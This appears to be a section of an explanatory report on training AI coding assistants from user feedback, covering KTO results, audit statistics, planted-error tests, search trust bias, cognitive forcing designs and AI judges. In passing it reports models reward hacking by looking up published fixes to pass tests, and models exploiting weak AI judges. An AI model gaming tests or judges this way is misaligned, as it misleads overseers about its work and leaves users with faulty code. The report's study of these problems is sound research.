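The team compared three ways of training on these sessions. The first imitated all of the assistant's turns equally. The second gave slightly more weight to turns with positive feedback and slightly less to those with negative feedback. The third, a version of KTO, made turns with positive feedback more likely and those with negative feedback less likely, while still imitating the neutral ones.

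The third method, KTO, did best on all five of the team's benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix real bugs and automated tests check the fixes, the model solved 54.2% of the tasks after plain imitation, 55.2% with the weights and 59.8% with KTO. On a benchmark of the company's own engineering work, KTO raised the score from 14.8% to 28.1%. These gains are relative to plain imitation of the same sessions, so they measure the value of the feedback rather than the improvement over the model before training.

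The feedback also seems to have improved how the model behaved when it failed. On unsolved tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an AI judge rated its communication 26.5% higher than after plain imitation, and the Qwen Team says the model explained problems to users more clearly. Training on approvals had the opposite effect in the example of the bugs an assistant can't fix.

Complaints are a better training signal than silence because a user has to notice something before she can complain. If she checks less, she will complain less often, but each complaint is still good evidence of a problem. Her silence becomes weaker evidence that the output was right, because she may not have looked.

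Users do sometimes complain about correct work, but the language model that sorted the messages classified only about 0.8% of the complaints as unfair. The model may have misclassified some complaints, and these users were experienced engineers. Among people using the Caskade aid, by contrast, most of the rejected recommendations would have been correct at realistic error rates.

Even accurate complaints cover only the errors that users notice. The Qwen Team's examples include programs that crashed, a delete button missing from a page and a layout still wrong after a fix. An engineer would notice these without looking for them. The function that drops the last page of orders would have led to a neutral message, or none. Training that removes only the errors users notice may leave the hidden ones in place or even favour them, since users catch some kinds of error more often than others.

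Silence still influenced the training, because the model imitated the neutral turns. Suppose one in 20 of those turns contained an error the engineer had missed. For every 100 user messages, the model would then learn from 20 complaints but also imitate nearly four of these errors.

However, imitating a turn that contains an error may not do much harm. When the Qwen Team left out the turns that users had complained about, the average score on three benchmarks fell from 41.8% to 37.2%. Those turns apparently still contained a lot of useful work, and turns with unnoticed errors probably do too.

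The benchmarks can't show how much harm the unnoticed errors did, because automated tests cover only the cases someone thought to test. The order function would pass if its tests never used an exact multiple of a hundred. Tests may therefore miss some of the same errors that users miss, and a model could score higher while making more of them. Tests are also a poor measure of whether code is secure or easy to maintain.

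A model can also pass the tests without solving the task. In a separate part of the paper, the Qwen Team used test results as the reward and found models taking shortcuts, such as looking up the published fix. Across three versions of SWE-bench, models passed 28.6% of the tasks this way. The team cut this to 0.6% by adding better task screening and monitoring.

Still, a model that learned from real users' reactions became better at fixing real bugs, so any harm from unnoticed errors was too small to cancel the benefit on these tests. The result may depend on the users. These engineers objected to a fifth of the assistant's turns, and people who check less would leave more errors unmentioned, which could be mistaken for approval. The paper does not report whether the engineers' checking changed over time.

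All three training methods gave the neutral turns full weight, so comparing the methods can't show whether imitating those turns helped or harmed the model. Training a fourth version without the neutral turns would be more informative, especially if experts also checked a sample of those turns for errors the engineers had missed.

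## Tests of methods for getting reliable labels

A developer can't tell from an approval log how many approved outputs are wrong. The most direct way to find out is to pay experts to check some of the approved outputs.

### Auditing a random sample

Suppose users approve 1,000 outputs. Experts check a random sample of 100 and find that four are wrong. The best estimate is that 4% of the approved outputs, or 40 of the 1,000, are wrong. Because a different sample could have given a different count, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 10% (with 95% confidence), or about 10 to 100 outputs.

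The catch rate is just as uncertain. If users also rejected 30 outputs, all of them wrong, the best estimate is that they caught 30 of 70 errors, or 43%. If users approved 10 errors, the catch rate would be 75%, and if they approved 100, it would be 23%. A developer who corrects for missed errors would count each rejection as 2.3 errors on the best estimate, but the right number could be from 1.3 to 4.3.

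Larger audits narrow the range of plausible error rates slowly. If experts check 400 approvals from a much larger log and find 16 errors, the range is still about 2% to 6%. If they check 100 approvals and find no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

Auditing is a slow way to clean training data. At 15 minutes per output, experts need 25 hours to audit 100 approvals, or about six hours for each error found. They correct four labels, and about 36 errors remain among the 900 approvals they didn't check. Auditing is much more practical for estimating the error rate, because the precision of the estimate depends on the number of audits and hardly at all on the size of the log. Checking 400 approvals gives nearly as good an estimate for a million approvals as for ten thousand.

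Experts also make mistakes. If they find only 80% of the errors in the outputs they check, finding four suggests that there were five. They should probably judge each output without knowing that a user approved it, because even expert annotators in *The LLM Effect* agreed with a model far more often when they could see its suggestions.

### Planting known errors

A developer can test how well users check outputs by showing them some that it knows are wrong and counting how many they reject. Airports have long used a version of this called threat image projection. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. When the security officer presses a button to report the item, the system immediately reveals that it was planted and shows the bag again without it.

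Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 officers saw at one European airport over four years. They compared these with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers who found more planted images also did better in the covert tests. Officers whose planted-image score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item.

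However, officers found 79% of the real items and a larger share of the planted images. A developer who relied on planted errors could therefore overestimate the catch rate. If users catch 79 of 100 real errors but 90% of planted ones, the developer would estimate that there were 88 real errors and that users had approved nine of them, when they had actually approved 21.

One reason may be that planted images can look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers rated 600 of these images. They judged about a third to contain a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% when the software had placed the item among loose things in a tray and 8% when the item was in a bag.

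A program that inserts bugs into code might leave similar traces, such as a variable named in an unusual style. Reusing the model's own mistakes would be more realistic, but a developer would need to include some that users had rejected. Mistakes found by auditing approved outputs have all got past at least one user, so they are probably harder to spot than average.

Checkers can also learn to recognise planted errors. Officers at the airport found more of the planted images over the years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the officers had become better at the job or had learned to recognise the images.

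Measuring how well each person catches errors requires many planted errors. In the first years, an officer had to see about 100 planted images before differences between officers' scores reflected ability more than luck (a reliability of 0.7, a common minimum). Later, when most officers scored close to the maximum, an officer had to see up to 189. The airport planted an image in about one bag in 34, so an officer had to screen about 3,400 bags to see 100 images. Most users of an AI assistant would need a long time to review that many outputs. A developer who only wants the average catch rate can spread the 100 errors over many users. If the true rate is 27%, the estimate will usually be within about nine percentage points of it.

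Planting errors also changes how people search. Becker and colleagues, whose extra displays helped students find rare targets, had students look for both a T and an O in another experiment. The extra displays mainly helped them find whichever letter appeared more often in those displays. Eye tracking indicated that students were drawn more to items that resembled the usual planted target, and didn't inspect more of each display. If a developer mostly plants wrong digits, users may get better at finding wrong digits but no better at noticing that a function drops the last page of orders.

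Buser and colleagues warn of another side effect. Officers who only encounter planted threats may assume that a bag is safe once they learn from the system that it contains no planted item. A programmer who questions a line of code and learns that it isn't a planted bug could make the same mistake.

### Consent, and who gives it

Many users would object to a product that deliberately gives them wrong answers, and a planted bug could do real damage if it stayed in their code. The airport system avoids most of the deception because officers know that it monitors them and learn immediately whether each item they report was planted. It also adds no danger, since the planted gun is never actually in the bag. A developer could similarly ask users for permission, reveal each planted error as soon as they respond, and replace it before any code runs. Biechy and colleagues' conditions for safe tests,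 which include consent and low stakes, support a similar approach. But users who expect planted errors may check more carefully than they otherwise would.

Consent also creates a selection problem. Suppose 40% of users agree to take part and catch 60% of the errors they see, while everyone else catches 10%. The average catch rate is then 30%. If 1,000 outputs contain 50 errors, users will reject 15 of them. A developer who knows only the volunteers' catch rate will divide 15 by 60% and estimate 25 errors, half the true number.

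Airports have less of this problem because the test is part of the job. In the European Union, officers who score below a threshold have to take extra training. Someone who pays for a coding assistant can refuse to take part or switch to another product. Auditing random approvals avoids this problem, if the developer has permission to review everyone's outputs, because it doesn't require users to do anything differently.

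### Using signs that someone checked

A cheaper approach is to give more weight to approvals from users who seem to have checked the output. In the earlier example with 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, users checked 30% of the outputs and found 90% of the errors in those. Errors made up 3.7% of all approved outputs but only 0.5% of those approved after a check. A developer who could identify the approvals that followed a check would therefore have much better labels, though fewer than a third as many.

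The difficulty is telling which outputs users checked. Suppose the developer counts any output that stayed open for 30 seconds as checked. This includes every output that users did check, but also a third of the others, which stayed open while people answered the phone or got coffee. Errors then make up 2.5% of the selected approvals, and most of the improvement is lost.

Experiments with people give mixed support for using time or effort as a sign of checking. In a process-control task, the people who followed false advice tended to be those who had checked least. But recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study sped up with hardly any loss of accuracy, and judges in Wen and colleagues' study missed more errors without spending less time. Time spent may also depend on the output's length, so a developer who gave more weight to slowly read outputs could end up training the model to write longer ones.

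Edits and test runs are more specific signals. A programmer who corrects a line has almost certainly read it, and her version gives the model a better answer to learn from. But her correction reveals little about the rest of the function. If she runs tests, the log records whether the code passed, but they can miss the same errors she does.

Keeping only the approvals that users checked also changes the mix of examples. People are more likely to check outputs that look odd or concern something important, so the training data would underrepresent routine-looking work, where users may be most likely to overlook a mistake.

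### Waiting for errors to surface

The developer could instead wait and see what happens to the approved output. If a programmer later reverts a change or someone reports a bug in it, the developer can withdraw the positive label. This can catch errors that nobody noticed at the time, including the missing orders.

How much it helps depends on how many errors surface and how quickly. Suppose 60% of the approved errors in the same example eventually cause visible trouble, half of them in the first 30 days, half of the rest in the next 30, and so on. The table shows what would remain if the developer removed each error as it surfaced.

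| Waiting time | Approved errors left | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | 3.7% |
| 30 days | 25.6 | 2.6% |
| 90 days | 17.3 | 1.8% |
| Indefinite | 14.6 | 1.5% |

After 90 days the labels are twice as good, but they apply to an old model's output. A company that releases a new version several times a day would be correcting mistakes that its current version may no longer make. It could use fresh approvals for quick updates and keep the older, cleaner labels for larger updates or for testing whether the quick ones had done harm.

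Waiting cannot remove errors that never surface. Some of these may be harmless, such as a bug in a script that nobody runs again, but others may be serious. A security weakness, for example, can stay in a program for years without causing a visible failure. If a developer removes only the errors that surface, the ones that never do will make up a growing share of those that remain.

Later outcomes can also make good code look wrong, because programmers sometimes revert it when the plan changes or when it conflicts with something else. The developer therefore needs to know why a programmer removed a change before treating it as a mistake.

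### Correcting for trust in search results

Search engines that learn from clicks have a similar problem. People click on the top results partly because they trust the ranking, so irrelevant results may stay at the top. Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, tried to correct for this with a model of how people click.

In the model, a user looks at the result in position *k* with probability θ. If she looks at it and it is relevant, she clicks with probability *a*. If it is irrelevant, she clicks by mistake with probability *b*. All three probabilities can differ between positions. For a result that has probability *q* of being relevant, the chance of a click is

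θ[*aq* + *b*(1 − *q*)].

The formula for approvals is a special case where users see every output (θ = 1), approve every correct one (*a* = 1) and miss a share *b* = 1 − *vd* of the wrong ones.

Agarwal and colleagues fitted the model to millions of searches in Gmail and Google Drive. Once people had looked at a relevant result, its position had little effect on whether they clicked on it. But they clicked on irrelevant results much more often when those were near the top.

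The correction multiplies each click by *a*/(*a* + *b*), so clicks count for less where mistakes are common. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.6 at the top of the list, a click there counts as 0.63. If *b* is 0.2 further down, a click there counts as 0.83. A separate factor corrects for results that people never looked at. In a live test on Gmail, with about 100 million searches for each version, the share of searches that led to a click was 0.33% higher than with an older correction that ignored trust.

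This is a small gain, and only part of it can come from modelling trust. A version that ignored trust but used a similar method to estimate how often people looked at each position gained 0.26%, although that gain could have been chance. The test also measured success by clicks. If people click on irrelevant results because they trust the ranking, more clicks don't necessarily mean better results.

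The method assumes that trust depends only on a result's position, so it treats a misleading title at the top as attracting no more mistaken clicks than an obviously irrelevant one. Its weights are also based on the assumption that results are equally likely to be relevant or irrelevant in every position, which shouldn't be true of a working search engine.

*When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) proves that no method that only reweights clicks can remove trust bias. Suppose 60% of people who look at an irrelevant top result click on it. That result should be scored zero, but multiplying its clicks by a positive number can't produce zero. The paper's alternative subtracts the clicks expected from mistakes, then rescales the rest. If a result in the same position gets 80 clicks per 100 looks, that is 20 more than an irrelevant one would get. The most it could get is 40 more,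 so its estimated chance of being relevant is 50%.

For approvals, this gives the same answer as Natarajan and colleagues' correction, which likewise works only with an accurate catch rate.

Search engines can learn about users' trust by comparing clicks on similar results in different positions. An AI assistant usually shows one output, but a developer could compare how new and experienced users respond to similar outputs. Suppose new users reject 2.7 times as many. If neither group rejects correct outputs, new users must catch 2.7 times as many errors. But the catch rates for new and experienced users could be 72% and 27%, or 36% and 13.5%. To find the actual rates, the developer would still need some outputs that it knows are wrong.

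### Modelling what users leave unsaid

The reward-modelling method by Wang and colleagues corrects mainly for the opposite mistake, in which a developer assumes that a user who didn't copy or click on an answer disliked it. It does this well in simulations. On one dataset, a reward model that counted every uncopied answer as bad explained 15% of the variation in the true ratings. Their method explained 52%, and the best competing method explained 48%. A language model trained with the resulting rewards also gave safer answers on three benchmarks.

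Wang and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased if it correctly estimates how likely it is that the user liked each answer and how likely the user is to act. This is hard to do because the copy rate alone gives only the product of the two probabilities. If users copy 30% of answers of some kind, they may like 60% and copy half of those, or like 30% and copy them all.

Errors that users copy remain a problem, and Wang and colleagues leave mistaken positive feedback, such as misclicks, for future work. A developer could add a group for copied errors to the model, but would have to estimate the group's size from audits or planted errors.

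### Getting people to check again

All of these corrections work with whatever checking users already do. Another approach is to design the product so that they check more.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three such designs. The study analysed results from 199 people who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong for a quarter of the meals. One design made people decide for themselves before they saw the advice, another made them click to see it, and the third made them wait 30 seconds for it. The comparison group saw the advice and an explanation of it immediately.

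When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people with the new designs followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for the comparison group. The two groups didn't reliably differ in how often they followed the AI's complete wrong suggestion, including the replacement. The three designs did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting or clicking.

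With the new designs, people rejected more bad advice but also more good advice, so they were no more accurate overall. The averages imply that when the AI was right, they picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with 72% in the comparison group. The designs may still be useful for collecting training labels. The gap between how often people accepted right and wrong advice rose from about 8 percentage points to 19, so their approvals became more informative about which advice was right.

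*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, is only partly right that participants disliked the designs. The designs' average preference rating was 3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78 for the ordinary designs, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants did find the designs more complex, but only those who enjoy demanding thought clearly preferred the ordinary ones. These participants also benefited most from the designs, which reduced how often they followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient from 77% to 57%.

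Even a mild dislike could matter in a product that people are free to stop using. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva told Communications of the ACM that consumers typically abandon systems that demand mental effort, no matter how much those systems would improve their decisions. If the least careful users leave or switch the feature off, the remaining approvals will look better, partly because the group giving them has changed.

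A newer paper, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), tested the effect of asking people questions about an AI's plan. The researchers gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft from an AI. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

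The questions about assumptions worked best, reducing overreliance without increasing mental load. Asking both kinds of question was no better and may have been worse. Yet participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful, so a developer who relied on user ratings would have chosen the less effective kind.

Each session lasted about an hour, so the experiment can't show whether people would still think about the questions after answering hundreds of them. The same language model wrote both the plans and the questions about their assumptions. In real use, a model that doesn't detect its own mistaken assumption may not write a question about it.

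Research on visual search gives some reason to be cautious about designs that only slow people down. Becker and colleagues review experiments in which neither a forced delay nor live feedback about unsearched parts of the picture stopped people from missing rare targets. Asking people which item looked most like the target, instead of whether there was a target, did work. But when they also had to say whether the chosen item really was a target, they went back to missing rare ones.

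A developer could ask programmers which line of a change is most likely to be wrong. That might make them read the change, but their answer wouldn't be a label, because even correct code has a most suspicious line. Someone would still have to judge whether that line was wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using demanding designs only in the small share of cases where they are likely to help most. To measure the catch rate, the developer would need to choose some of these cases at random, since users may behave differently on outputs the system selected as risky.

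### Adding tests and AI judges

If users won't check AI output, a developer can have software check it. Automatic permission review similarly has software handle approvals in place of the user. Users get fewer prompts, but the approvals are then the software's decisions and no longer provide independent feedback from a person.

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team, which trained a model on engineers' complaints, compares the main methods. Automated tests are cheap and fairly hard to fool, but they cover only a small part of what users want. AI judges can assess more of what users want at low cost, but a model in training may learn to exploit their weaknesses. Expert reviewers can assess much of what users want and are hard to fool, but they are too expensive to use on a large scale.

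Tests can also be wrong. The team found coding tasks whose tests checked something unrelated to the instructions, or required the program to reproduce a spelling mistake. It built an AI judge to find such tasks by exploring the code and running commands. Training on the tasks that passed this filter improved a model's results on two benchmarks and made little difference on a third.

The judge was good at recognising unclear instructions but less good at deciding whether the tests matched the instructions. On the matching question, the majority of three verdicts from the same model scored 75 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Using five verdicts raised the score to 78, while keeping three but giving the judge examples and the correct solution raised it to 81. The differences are small, but they suggest that outside information can help at least as much as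 asking the same model more often.

The reliability of a label also depends on what the judge examines. For web pages, the team found that judges that only read the source code could give higher scores to code that was merely longer. A judge that opened the page in a browser and used it was harder to fool. A judge that ran the order function on exactly 200 orders would find the missing page, even if it had not noticed the bug in the code.

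An AI judge is most useful if it catches errors that both users and the original model miss. Suppose it flags 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct outputs. In the example with 36.5 approved errors, about seven would remain, and the share of errors among the remaining approvals would fall from 3.7% to 0.8%. But if the errors that users miss are also harder for the judge to detect, and it flags only 40% of them, about 22 would remain and the share would be 2.4%.

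There are reasons to expect some overlap. A judge built on the same model as the assistant may have learned the same false fact or misread the same instruction. Developers can also create overlap by tuning the judge to agree with users, as the Copilot team did. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests that human and automatic reviewers can share blind spots, but it doesn't show how often a judge has the same blind spots as the model it grades. To measure that, experts would have to check a random sample of the outputs the judge passed.

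A judge can make expert audits more efficient even if it is too unreliable to replace them. With the 80% catch rate, it would flag about 77 of the approvals, and experts who checked all of these would find about 29 errors. If they checked 77 approvals at random, they would find about three. The developer would still need experts to check some of the unflagged approvals. About 0.8% of those would be errors, so experts who checked a hundred would usually find no more than one.
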